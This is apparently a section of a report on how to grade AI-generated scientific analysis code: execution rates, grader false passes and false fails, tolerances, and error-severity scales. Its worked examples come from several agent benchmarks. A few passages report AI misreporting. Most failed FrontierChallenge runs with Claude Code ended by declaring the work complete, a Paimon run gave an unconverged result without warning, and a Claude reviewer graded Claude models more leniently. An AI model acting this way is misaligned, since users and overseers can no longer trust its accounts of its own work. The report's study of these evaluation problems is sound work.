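*NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate for a system of four language-model agents that plans, writes and revises analyses of brain recordings. Of the 325 attempts examined, on three datasets covering Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and working memory, 300 ran (92.3%). Code errors, such as wrong variable references and labels in the wrong format, caused 17 of the 25 failures (68%). The other 8 scripts failed because they imported libraries that the sandbox blocked. If those libraries had been available and the 8 scripts had no other errors, the rate would have been 94.8%.

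One request can include several attempts, because the system may try several methods before it answers. The 92.3% is therefore not comparable with the 41% for LAMMPS scripts.

The execution rate also leaves out timeouts. A script that runs for more than 300 seconds scores zero in the system's main results but isn't counted among the 325 attempts. The omission matters most for BrainOmni, one of the pretrained models the system can use to extract features from recordings. On the Alzheimer's data, analyses using BrainOmni averaged 20.8 out of 100 over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 28.8. Three scores near 55 and five zeros would produce almost exactly those figures, so about five of the eight runs probably timed out. With more time, all eight finished, in 318 to 680 seconds, and the average rose to 62.3, which moved BrainOmni from last to first among the seven configurations. Adding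 five timeouts to the 325 attempts would lower the execution rate to 90.9%, and the full number of timeouts is unknown.

Liu and colleagues state that both kinds of failure produce explicit errors rather than silently wrong results. This is true of the 25 failures by definition, because they found them by looking for scripts that raised errors. It doesn't show whether the 300 scripts that ran gave correct results. The BrainOmni reruns provide some evidence of silent failures. Scripts that finished had stored the results for individual patient groups under inconsistent names, and Liu and colleagues couldn't establish which result belonged to which group. They left those figures out and plan to add an agent that checks labels and output shapes. A label mismatch that raises no error is more serious than one that makes an attempt fail, because it could attach the Alzheimer's result to the healthy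 group.

### Why scripts crash

The typical cause of failure depends on how strong the model is. In *SciCodePile*'s failure analysis, syntax errors account for about 85% to 87% of failures by the older StarCoder2 models, which were not trained to follow instructions, while GPT-5 often left out required fields. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) finds that weaker models writing quantum solvers fail mainly through broken code and misused library functions. Vangala and colleagues attribute 50 of the 95 failures in their study to bugs in the code, including wrong assumptions about where files are. But only 13 of the 95 were in Python, so their breakdown is weak evidence about scientific scripts.

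Most causes can reflect either the model or the test setup, depending on what the model knew:

| Cause | Points to the model if | Points to the setup if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path or variable name | The instruction or the files gave the right one | The instruction was wrong, or the model had no way to look |
| Invented function | Almost always | The documentation supplied was wrong |
| Outdated function | The model knew the library version | Nobody stated the version |
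| Mismatched array shapes | The model knew the data's dimensions | The data description was wrong or missing |
| Missing package | The model had to list its packages | The evaluator had to install them |
| Blocked library | The instruction listed the permitted ones | The instruction didn't mention the restriction |
| Timeout or memory overrun | The reference program fits easily | The reference program barely fits |

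Errors from invented functions are the ones most clearly the model's fault. Several LAMMPS scripts set the projectile's speed with a plausible but nonexistent "velocity add" command. Models can also invent whole packages, although ordinary analysis seems to provoke this less. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, used up its retries on 86 of 300 prompts, many of them designed to elicit invented names, but on none of the 20 data-engineering prompts. Outdated functions are harder to blame on the model, because a model that isn't told the library version has to guess it. Ayon and colleagues found that open models often fail to infer the library versions a program needs.

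An array-shape error can crash a script or go unnoticed, depending on the array's dimensions. The temperature grid from the first section has 25 latitudes and 53 longitudes. If a script using the Python library NumPy multiplies this grid by a list of 25 latitude weights, it crashes, because NumPy matches the list against the 53 longitudes. On a grid with 25 of each, the same line would run but apply the latitude weights to the longitudes. In general programming, *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) attributes up to 59.9% of runtime errors in C++ to a related mistake, reading past the end of an array.

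An evaluator can separate the two kinds of cause by rerunning each crashed script, unchanged, with the usual packages installed, no library blocked and several times the time limit. If the script now runs, the setup stopped it the first time. The evaluator can then report E under the original limits and the number of crashes that disappeared.

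## Deciding whether the result is correct

After a script runs, a grader must decide whether its output is correct. The grader can accept a wrong result (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail). The specialists who checked the tests in *AInsteinBench* looked for both errors, because a test that covers too little accepts bad fixes and one that covers too much rejects good ones. Either error distorts the task success rate, S, and conditional correctness, C.

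### Matching the grader to the output

The choice of grader depends mainly on what the task produces.

| Grader | Suits | Can wrongly pass | Can wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit or exact match | Counts, names and categories in a fixed format | A lucky guess | Different rounding, order or notation |
| Numerical tolerance | Means, slopes and other measured quantities | A wrong method that lands close to the reference | A valid method that lands outside the range |
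| Score threshold | Predictive models | A model that saw the test data | A sound model just below the line |
| Comparison of figures by a model | Maps and plots | A polished plot of wrong numbers | An unusual but valid design |
| Expert rubric | Long, open-ended analyses | A convincing write-up of a wrong result | A valid method that the rubric's author didn't foresee |

A bit-for-bit comparison of two files suits a rerun of the same program on the same machine, but it is a poor test of a newly written script, because two correct scripts can order their columns differently or round at different steps. Requiring an exact match on a single answer works better if the instructions specify its format. *AutoSciBench* (2026) builds every task around one answer in a specified format, and a language model then checks whether the question and data allow only one answer.

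Exact comparison of whole tables can easily reject correct results. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for building data pipelines, found correct columns that failed because of small differences in rounding, row order, percentage format or the symbol for a missing value. The auditors changed the evaluation script to treat such variants as equal. They then checked both the old and new scripts against human labels on 50 columns, including 20 that only the new script accepted. This check is sensible because a looser script can also accept wrong answers.

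A numerical tolerance accepts any number close enough to the reference. For example, *DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, accepts a correlation coefficient within 0.01 of the expected value. If the tolerance is a percentage, the units matter. For the 6.1 °C mean temperature in the first section, 1% is 0.06 degrees, but for the same mean in kelvin it is 2.8 degrees. An absolute tolerance in degrees avoids this problem.

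A predictive model has no single right output, so the grader scores its predictions on hidden test data and requires a minimum score. In one ScienceAgentBench task, Chen and colleagues require a model of drug toxicity and approval to reach a ROC-AUC of 0.77. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A threshold leaves the choice of method open, but it is partly luck whether a model near the threshold scores 0.769 and fails or 0.771 and passes.

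For tasks that produce a figure, Chen and colleagues ask GPT-4o to compare it with the reference figure. They average three scores, and the figure passes if the average is at least 60 out of 100. Since a model may favor its own work, *DSAgentBench* has Gemini 2.5 Pro judge GPT-4o's figures and GPT-4o judge all the others. A judge that sees only the picture would probably pass a plot that wrongly shows the unweighted mean temperature, because the seasonal cycle looks right. If the script also has to save the plotted numbers, comparing them with the reference values within an ordinary tolerance can catch the error.

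An expert rubric lists requirements and awards points for each, so a run can earn a high score and still fail. In *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which tests agents on 97 scientific workflows, average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9, but pass rates were only 3.1% to 20.6%. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a set of legal tasks, the average run passed 29% of the checks, but only 0.17% of runs passed them all. A report of S therefore has to state how many requirements a run must meet to count as correct.

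### Setting a tolerance from repeated runs

Many analyses involve randomness, so even the reference program gives slightly different answers each time. The evaluator can run it several times and accept anything inside a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next run 95% of the time:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose three runs give accuracies of 0.812, 0.815 and 0.818. The mean is 0.815, s is 0.003 and t is 4.30, so the interval is 0.800–0.830. With ten runs and the same mean and standard deviation, t falls to 2.26 and the interval narrows to 0.808–0.822.

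Princeton researchers used this method, with three runs, to set the tolerances in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published results from a paper's code and data. The method failed on some deterministic results, as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains. All three runs gave the same number, so s was zero and the interval had no width. A correct answer that differed only because computers round at each step of a calculation (in Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004) fell outside the interval. The tolerance therefore needs a minimum, such as half a unit in the last digit that the paper reports.

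A 95% interval also rejects 5% of correct runs by design. If a task checks ten independent numbers, a correct run has only a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all ten within range. Using a 99.5% interval for each number raises this to 95%, but keeping such an interval narrow takes more than three reference runs. With three, the interval in the example would extend from 0.766 to 0.864.

Repeated runs of one program measure how much its results vary from randomness, but not how much results vary between valid methods. If the instruction leaves the method open, the evaluator should also run a second valid method and widen the tolerance to include its result.

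The tolerance must be small enough to reject results from plausible but wrong methods. In the first section's global warming example, leaving out the area weights made the trend about 20% too high, which a 10% tolerance would catch. But that tolerance would accept GPT-5's flawed river-basin averages, which were within 1–2% of the right values. When no tolerance separates valid methods from invalid ones, the task needs different data or a check of the code itself.

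### ScienceAgentBench from 2024 to 2026

Chen and colleagues measured four things on the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench. The first two, valid execution rate and success rate, correspond to E and S. The third, CodeBERTScore, measures how similar the generated program is to the reference program by comparing numerical representations of their words and symbols. The fourth is the cost in API fees.

They tested six models in up to three harnesses: direct prompting (a single-shot run), OpenHands (a general-purpose agent with a command line and a web browser) and self-debugging. Each model tried every task three times, and the main results include only the best attempt, which raises all the figures. Each cell below lists E, S and code similarity for runs without extra background from experts.

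| Model | Direct prompting | OpenHands | Self-debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.4 / 5.9 / 81.5 | 30.4 / 6.9 / 63.5 | 80.4 / 13.7 / 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35.3 / 3.9 / 79.4 | 52.0 / 5.9 / 65.8 | 78.4 / 14.7 / 82.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 47.1 / 13.7 / 83.2 | 53.9 / 9.8 / 72.5 | 83.3 / 23.5 / 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 / 11.8 / 82.6 | 78.4 / 19.6 / 83.1 | 83.3 / 22.6 / 84.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.0 / 17.7 / 83.6 | 87.3 / 21.6 / 83.6 | 92.2 / 32.4 / 86.4 |
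| o1-preview | 70.6 / 34.3 / 87.1 | Not tested | 92.2 / 42.2 / 88.4 |

With self-debugging, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced running code for 92.2% of the tasks and solved 32.4%, so 35% of the programs that ran were correct (C = 35%). OpenAI's o1-preview solved 42.2% at 11 times the cost per task, but its C was still only 46%.

As in the tests of short functions, code similarity was a poor proxy for correctness. With direct prompting, Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.5 on similarity and solved 5.9% of the tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three times as many but scored only two points higher. That difference arises because Chen and colleagues set the similarity of every successful program to 100. Excluding successful programs, the average similarity is (81.5 − 5.9) / (1 − 0.059) = 80.3 for Llama and 80.1 for Claude. The same calculation gives between 78 and 81 for every direct-prompting and self-debugging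 result in the table, so failed programs resembled the reference about equally closely whichever model wrote them.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the tests with background notes from experts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with self-debugging, the notes lowered E from 92.2% to 86.3% but raised S from 32.4% to 34.3%. Models sometimes wrote code without the notes that ran but achieved little, such as saving an empty figure. With notes, they tried to use the specialist tools the task needed and crashed more often.

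Two evaluators, who didn't know which programs had passed, then used a rubric to rate each of the 102 programs Claude wrote in the runs with notes. The passing and failing programs differed in how they loaded, processed and modeled the data, but not in how they formatted and saved the output. The ratings also exposed a weakness of rubrics, because each one followed a single reference program. If that program trained a neural network, an evaluator could mark down a random forest that predicted well enough to pass.

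Later scores are not obviously higher. On Princeton's leaderboard for the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 leads with 33.3%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 30.4% each and Claude Opus 4.1 at 27.5%. These figures come from one attempt per task, so comparing them with the best-of-three results understates the progress. GPT-4o with self-debugging has 22.6% in the table above, but *SciNav* (2026) reports an average of only 14.7% for the same version. The Princeton team has since stopped adding new models, according to a notice on its *SciCode Leaderboard*.

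Two projects from 2026 provide newer results, but they used older or smaller models, so their figures are not a good guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. *SciNav*'s agent raised GPT-4o's average to 16.1%, with 66.0% of the programs running. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on similar tasks and raised its average from 14.7% to 18.9%. It also corrected nine instructions, two reference programs and one reference output in ScienceAgentBench, which changed both averages by less than half a percentage point.

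### Correct results that graders rejected

On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an agent receives a paper's code, installs the software it needs, runs it and answers questions about the results. The official results table, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% with Princeton's own harness and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Claude Code score rose to 95% after the Princeton team corrected grading errors by hand.

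The harness made the larger difference here, but Claude Code didn't help every model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with Princeton's harness and 42% with Claude Code, so an evaluator can't assume that all models will score highest with the same harness.

The rise from 78% to 95% came from correcting for problems in nine tasks. In eight of them, the grader had penalized tiny rounding differences or rejected a valid reading of the instructions. The ninth needed a dataset that was no longer online, so the team removed that task. Opus 4.5 then failed only two tasks.

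Most of these errors went unnoticed when the best agents scored about 20%, which makes sense because a grader can only wrongly fail an answer that is correct. Suppose a grader rejects a fifth of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. An agent that is right 20% of the time then loses 4 points and scores 16%, while an agent that is right 95% of the time loses 19 points and scores 76%.

The 95% score isn't comparable with the others in the results table, because the team didn't regrade the other agents. The team also describes rechecking rejected answers but not accepted ones, and rechecking rejected answers alone can only raise a score.

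Physicists found similar errors in harder tasks. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks drawn from the research of 42 physicists. Each task requires numerical results and a scientific paper. A script checks the numbers, and a reviewer agent checks the work against a rubric. To pass, a run must satisfy the script and every rubric item that the task's author considers essential to scientific validity.

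Scores would be much higher if only the numbers were checked. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest pass rate, satisfied the script in 45.8% of its runs but passed overall in only 27.4%. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 31.5% and 8.3%. A run that satisfies the script can still fail because its paper is badly argued or because it reached correct numbers by an invalid method.

The physicists reviewed all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra and found that nine had been wrongly marked as failures. Faults in the task, such as an overly strict tolerance or an unclear instruction, caused eight of the errors, and the reviewer agent caused the other. Correcting them raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. Only 34 runs should have passed, so the graders had rejected 26% of the correct work.

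The choice of reviewer can also bias a comparison between models. The main reviewer was GPT-5.6 Sol. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the runs from the first round of testing, it agreed with Sol on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's runs but was more lenient with Claude models. Tu and colleagues also include judge bias in the list of grader faults they give for BenchGuard.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

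Regrading every run by hand is expensive. If the evaluator knows how often the grader errs, a formula can correct the overall rate instead. The true-pass rate is the share of correct results that the grader accepts, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong results that it accepts. Together they determine the observed rate:

observed rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

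Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Suppose a grader accepts 60% of all results, with a true-pass rate of 90% (the share of correct results it accepts) and a false-pass rate of 5% (the share of wrong results it accepts). The share of results that are correct is then (0.60 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.647, or about 65%. Of 100 results, the grader accepts about 58 of the 65 correct ones and 2 of the 35 wrong ones, for a total of 60.

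The formula corrects C. It should be applied to completed runs, because crashed runs fail before grading. Multiplying the corrected C by E gives S.

To estimate the two error rates, an expert has to grade a sample of the same results. Moussa and colleagues compared evaluation scripts written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with scripts written by doctoral students. The students spent 175 hours writing and checking their own scripts for 50 tasks, and both sets of scripts graded 424 completed solutions from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The two sets agreed on 87.5% of the verdicts. If the human-written scripts were always right, the machine-written ones had a true-pass rate of 66.1% and a false-pass rate of 9.0%.

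The 87.5% agreement is only slightly better than a script would achieve by rejecting every solution. These rates imply that only 59 of the 424 solutions were correct, so such a script would agree with the human-written ones 86.1% of the time. Moussa and colleagues also had the model write each script in one step, without planning it first, and those scripts reached the same 86.1% while accepting none of the correct solutions. The planned scripts accepted 39 of the 59 correct solutions and 33 of the 365 wrong ones, so only 54% of the solutions they accepted were correct, which is apparent from the two error rates but not from the agreement rate.

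The correction can change a published score considerably. On 75 other D3-Gym tasks, GPT-5.4's code ran for 62 and passed the machine-written scripts for 29, so S was 39%. The observed pass rate among completed runs was 29 / 62, or 46.8%. The corrected C is (0.468 − 0.090) / (0.661 − 0.090), or 66%. Multiplying this by an E of 83% raises S from 39% to 55%.

This 55% is a rough estimate. The true-pass rate comes from just 59 solutions, some of them to the same task, and the 50 tasks with human-written scripts seem to have been much harder than the 75 tasks. If the true-pass rate on those 75 were 80%, S would be 44%.

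Another option is to have an expert recheck separate random samples of the accepted and rejected results from the evaluation itself. In the 60% example, the expert would find about 97% of the accepted results correct and 16% of the rejected ones. The true rate is then 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.16, again about 65%. This is usually safer because it doesn't rely on error rates from other tasks or models.

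A single agreement figure isn't enough to make either correction. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* compared a model judge with two software developers on 90 construction-safety scripts. Agreement among the three was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but it doesn't separate false passes from false fails, so we can't use it to correct the study's finding that 45.3% of the scripts that ran were wrong.

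### Separate scores for the result and the process

A grader can also assess how an agent worked, but a single score combining process and result would not show which of the two was good. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each run two scores on 16 microscopy tasks from published studies. The outcome score compares the output files with reference data using standard measures, such as the overlap between the agent's outline of a cell and the reference outline. For the process score, Claude Sonnet 5 checks the code, logs and figures against an expert's rubric, which includes quality control and the choice of method. Only the outcome score determines the ranking.

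A careful-looking analysis was weak evidence of a correct result. The correlation between the process and outcome scores was 0.29 across 282 runs, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no linear relationship. It fell to 0.09 without the runs whose outcomes were near zero. The model judge isn't the only reason for the weak correlation, because it was −0.03 when a cell biologist rated the process in 20 of the runs.

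The biologist's ratings also show how the judge's errors distort the process score. The judge passed 27% of the rubric items that the biologist failed and failed 7% of those that the biologist passed. These errors nearly canceled out, so the judge was only two points too lenient on average. But with the same error rates, a run that met none of the requirements would score about 27%, one that met half would score 60%, and one that met all of them would score 93%. This may be why almost no run received a process score below 50%.

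An agent's own report cannot replace a grader. In *FrontierChallenge*, 75.5% of the failed runs with Claude Code ended with a message that the work was complete.

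## Grading how serious an error is

Pass-or-fail grading counts every wrong result equally. A warming trend that is 20% too high lowers the task success rate as much as a map with no coastlines, although a scientist would send the map back and might publish the trend. Severity grades should capture this difference, but people use "severity" for three separate properties of an error: how far off the result is, whether the error changes the scientific conclusion, and whether anyone would notice it.

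### Size, consequence and visibility

An error can have some of these properties without others, as the global temperature example from the first section shows. Leaving out the area weights made the average temperature obviously too low, but the warming trend still looked normal at 0.330 °C per decade instead of 0.276. How much the trend error matters depends on what the scientist wants to claim. It doesn't change the conclusion that the planet is warming, but it reverses the conclusion that warming is below 0.3 °C per decade.

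A small error can also be more serious than a large one. Suppose a study estimates an effect of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.10. The estimate is 2.1 standard errors from zero, just past the usual cutoff of 1.96 for statistical significance. A mistake that lowers the estimate by 10%, to 0.19, makes the effect non-significant. If the estimate were 2.0 with the same standard error, a mistake that doubled it would not change the conclusion that an effect exists.

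An evaluator can measure size, consequence and visibility separately. Size is the difference from the reference result divided by the tolerance, so 1 is the edge of what the grader accepts and 10 is far outside it. This ratio works for any units. To measure consequence, the evaluator writes down in advance what the correct result supports (a sign, a ranking, a value below some limit) and checks whether the generated result supports it too. To measure visibility, the evaluator shows the output to a specialist who hasn't seen the reference result and asks whether they would accept it. Visibility takes the most work to measure, and the answer depends partly on the specialist.

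### Severity, occurrence and detection in engineering

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a system can fail, work out the effects of each failure, and rank the failures so that they can fix the worst first. The US Department of Defense standard *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines severity by the worst consequence a failure could ultimately have, in injury, property damage or damage to the system. It has four severity categories: catastrophic, critical, marginal and minor.

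The standard treats how often a failure happens, and how an operator or maintenance crew could discover it, separately from its severity. An "undetectable failure" is one that no method would reveal to the operator, the hardware counterpart of a silent failure in code. The standard also traces each failure's effects at several levels, from the part itself to the whole system. Similarly, a wrong unit conversion can affect a column of numbers, then a regional average, then the conclusion of a paper, and its severity depends on how far it reaches.

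The comparison is loose, because the standard excludes software and FMEA mostly deals with failures that haven't happened yet. The worst potential consequence is also harder to establish for a figure than for a brake, because it depends on what somebody does with the figure.

Many industries rate a failure's severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number. A high detection rating means that the failure is hard to catch. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), a radiotherapy team selected failures with a risk priority number of at least 100 for further study. Failures of very different severity can get the same number. Quality Digest compares a failure rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240, but the first can kill a customer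 and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. The ratings are also only ranks, so a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4, and it is unclear what the product measures.

In their joint 2019 handbook, the North American and German car industries replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings with an action priority, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). Analysts look up this priority in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International added the method to its own FMEA standard, J1739, in 2021. The change doesn't always affect which failures rank highest. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026), both methods produced the same top seven, although some overlap was likely because both start from the same ratings.

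A benchmark of AI-written analysis code already measures how often an error occurs by counting the runs that contain it, so a severity grade shouldn't include frequency. Counting also avoids a weakness of FMEA, whose ratings are opinions about what might happen. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), hospital staff rated possible failures in the use of two antibiotics. Their severity and probability scores didn't correlate significantly with the hospital's incident reports and were much higher. The staff also left out missed doses, the most common failure in those reports. Incident reports are incomplete too, so this doesn't prove that the staff were wrong, but grading failures that have occurred is safer than predicting them.

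### Four scales for generated code

No standard severity scale exists for AI-written analysis, and the scales in use measure different things. Zhou and colleagues use the four outcomes from the first section (success, silent failure, obvious failure and crash) and call silent failure the most dangerous. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a multi-agent system that sets up, runs and analyzes simulations of atoms, and sorts its errors into benign, loud and silent.

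In *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on two computational experiments that needed little-known Python libraries. A script scored each program from 1 to 5. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied general-purpose and customer-service agents. They had GPT-4o read the full record of an agent's actions and score each error from 0 to 10.

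| Scale | Grades | What decides the grade | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Success, silent failure, obvious failure, crash | Exact match with a reference result, then appearance | Size of the error, effect on the conclusion, benign deviations |
| Park and colleagues | Benign, loud, silent | Effect on validity, then visibility | Size of the error, difference between a crash and an absurd result |
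| Fachada and colleagues | 1 no code, 2 crash, 3 wrong output format, 4 wrong values, 5 correct | How many automatic checks the program passes | Size of the error, effect on the conclusion, visibility |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 0–10, in five bands from informational to critical | A model's view of the harm | Distance from a reference result, visibility |

Zhou and colleagues count an output as a success only if its main numerical files match the reference bit for bit, and they count any other plausible output as a silent failure. Their silent failures may therefore include some benign deviations, such as a regional mean that differs only in the last digit because the script used full cell areas.

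Park and colleagues avoid this problem with their benign grade, but their loud grade combines crashes with absurd results, even though the two lead to different repairs. Only a crash can trigger self-debugging, so somebody has to look at the output to catch an absurd temperature.

The scale that Fachada and colleagues use measures how far a program gets, which is useful for diagnosing what went wrong. But it ranks a plausible wrong answer (4) just below a correct one and well above a crash (2), whereas Zhou and colleagues' scale treats the plausible wrong answer as more dangerous than the crash. A model that always returned wrong values in the right format would average 4.0, while a model that was right half the time and crashed otherwise would average 3.5. Fachada and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models on their share of perfect scores.

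Rabanser and colleagues instruct the judge to score "wrong output" as low severity, at 1.5 to 3 points, data integrity problems at 6 to 8, and data destruction at 8.5 or more. That order makes sense for an agent that can cancel flights and issue refunds, but it suits science badly, because a false finding is also a wrong output. However, theirs is the only one of the four scales designed to record damage outside the result. An agent that draws a correct figure but overwrites the raw data could get full marks on any of the others.

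### Where a benign error becomes a silent one

The boundaries between grades are matters of degree, as an example from Park and colleagues shows. A molecular dynamics program calculates the motion of atoms in small steps of time, which must be short compared with the fastest vibrations. Those of hydrogen atoms take roughly 10 femtoseconds (fs), and a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second. Suppose the instructions specify a step of 2 fs:

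| Step used | What happens | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fs | The simulation needs twice as many steps, but the result is valid | Benign |
| 3 fs | The simulation finishes with distorted thermodynamics | Silent |
| 10 fs | The simulation crashes immediately | Loud |

A grader who measures only how far a value is from the instruction can misjudge how serious an error is. If the instruction specifies a time step of 2 fs, steps of 1 fs and 3 fs are equally far off, but 1 fs is harmless and 3 fs corrupts the result. A step of 10 fs is even further off but less dangerous than 3 fs, because nobody can overlook the mistake.

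The boundary between an acceptable time step and a silent error also depends on the system being simulated. Paimon's instructions allow a step of 2 fs while the hydrogen atoms temporarily have the mass of tritium, which is about three times as heavy and vibrates more slowly. The step drops to 1 fs once the atoms have their normal mass back. The grader therefore can't rely on a general rule to identify silent errors and has to check how much the time step changes the result.

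Whether an error is silent can depend on a single warning in the final message. In one task, Paimon calculates how fast lithium ions diffuse through a battery electrolyte by fitting a straight line to their average squared displacement. If the fit's R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) is below 0.97, Paimon should extend the simulation. In four runs, R² was slightly below 0.97 and Paimon reported the diffusion rate anyway. In three of the reports, Paimon warned that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer simulation, so Park and colleagues graded these errors as benign. They graded the fourth as silent because the report had no warning.

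A warning deserves credit, but "benign" is a generous label because the number was equally unconverged in all four runs. A user who copied it into a table without the warning would have the same problem each time. A separate grade for flagged errors would be clearer, since it would record both that the result is doubtful and that the user knows it.

### How much data leakage inflates a score

An evaluator who can run the same analysis with and without a mistake can measure how large the mistake's effect is. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, did this for data leakage, which means building a predictive model with information that wouldn't be available when the prediction is made. Leakage makes a model look better than it is, usually with no visible sign of a problem, since the code runs and the score looks good.

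Sharma compared five kinds of leakage on eight datasets, with three types of model and five random splits into training and test data, for 600 comparisons. For each one, Sharma ran a faulty analysis and a clean analysis on the same split and measured the change in the model's ROC-AUC on the test data.

| Mistake | Average inflation, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, computed on all the data | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
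| Choosing the best input variables using all the data | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Rescaling the variables using all the data | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

The mistakes that inflated the score either used the test cases' outcomes or put the test cases into training. The last two used only the test cases' input values and made almost no difference to the score on average. They are still mistakes, and Sharma warns that they could matter more with other kinds of data.

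Inflating a score by about 0.02 can change a grade. The drug task in the previous section requires a ROC-AUC of 0.77. The average inflation in the first row of the table would raise a model's true score from 0.75 to 0.774, which would pass.

The same mistake can be harmless in one analysis and serious in another. Replacing categories with their average outcomes added 9.79 points to scores on a survey about extramarital affairs, where models without the error averaged 0.70. It added almost nothing on a wine dataset, where models without the error already scored nearly 1. The inflation is larger when categories are small, because each test case's own outcome then makes up more of its category's average. In a separate test, the inflation was 5.87 points with about two cases per category and 0.61 with fifty. The effect of a mistake also depends on the type of model. Duplicated test cases added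 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorize individual cases, but only 0.65 for logistic regression.

These figures don't justify a fixed penalty for each kind of leakage. Sharma added artificial noise variables and a meaningless category to the datasets to isolate two of the mistakes, so leakage may have a larger or smaller effect in real research. The figures also measure only how much leakage changes the score, and whether an extra point of ROC-AUC harms anyone depends on what people use the model for.

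### Thirty runs with Paimon and thirty with a single agent

Park and colleagues ran Paimon 30 times on the lithium task, ten times for each of three solvents. They then gave the task to a single GPT-5 agent, which had the same expert instructions and tools but had to do everything in one continuous session. They gave each run one severity grade, based on the result the user would receive.

| | No error | Benign | Loud | Silent |
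|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Single agent | 17 passed (no error or benign) | | 1 | 12 |

If benign errors count as correct, the task success rate, S, is 26 out of 30 (87%) for Paimon and 17 out of 30 (57%) for the single agent. Counting Paimon's three flagged results as failures would lower its S to 77%. Among results that a user would find believable, 4 of Paimon's 30 were wrong (13%), compared with 12 of the single agent's 29 (41%). The single agent's count excludes its one loud error, an unphysical diffusion rate caused by a faulty unit conversion.

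This comparison covers one task, and Park and colleagues point out that they didn't try to get the best possible performance from a single agent. The comparison is good evidence that these two setups differ on this task, but weak evidence that several agents are generally safer than one.

A weighted severity score combines such counts into one number:

score = (b × benign runs + l × loud runs + s × silent runs) / all runs

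Here b, l and s are the weights for benign, loud and silent errors, and a run without errors adds nothing. If a benign error adds 1 point, a loud one 3 and a silent one 10, Paimon's score is (4 × 1 + 4 × 10) / 30 = 1.47. The number of benign errors among the single agent's 17 passes is unknown, so its score lies between 4.10 (none) and 4.67 (all 17).

Other weights are equally defensible. A benchmark that measures only whether results are correct could ignore benign errors and count all the others equally. A laboratory with strict protocols might count every departure from the instructions. Each simulation takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor, so someone short of computing time might give the most weight to errors that leave a run with nothing usable.

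| Weights (benign, loud, silent) | Paimon | Single agent | Single agent's score divided by Paimon's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 3.3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.27 | 0.43 to 1.00 | 1.6 to 3.8 |
| 1, 3, 10 | 1.47 | 4.10 to 4.67 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| 0, 10, 1 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 5.5 |

Paimon does better with any sensible weights. It would do worse only if a benign error were weighted more than twice as heavily as a silent one. But its advantage ranges from 1.6 to 5.5 times depending on the weights, so a claim that one system's errors are "three times less severe" means little unless the weights are stated.

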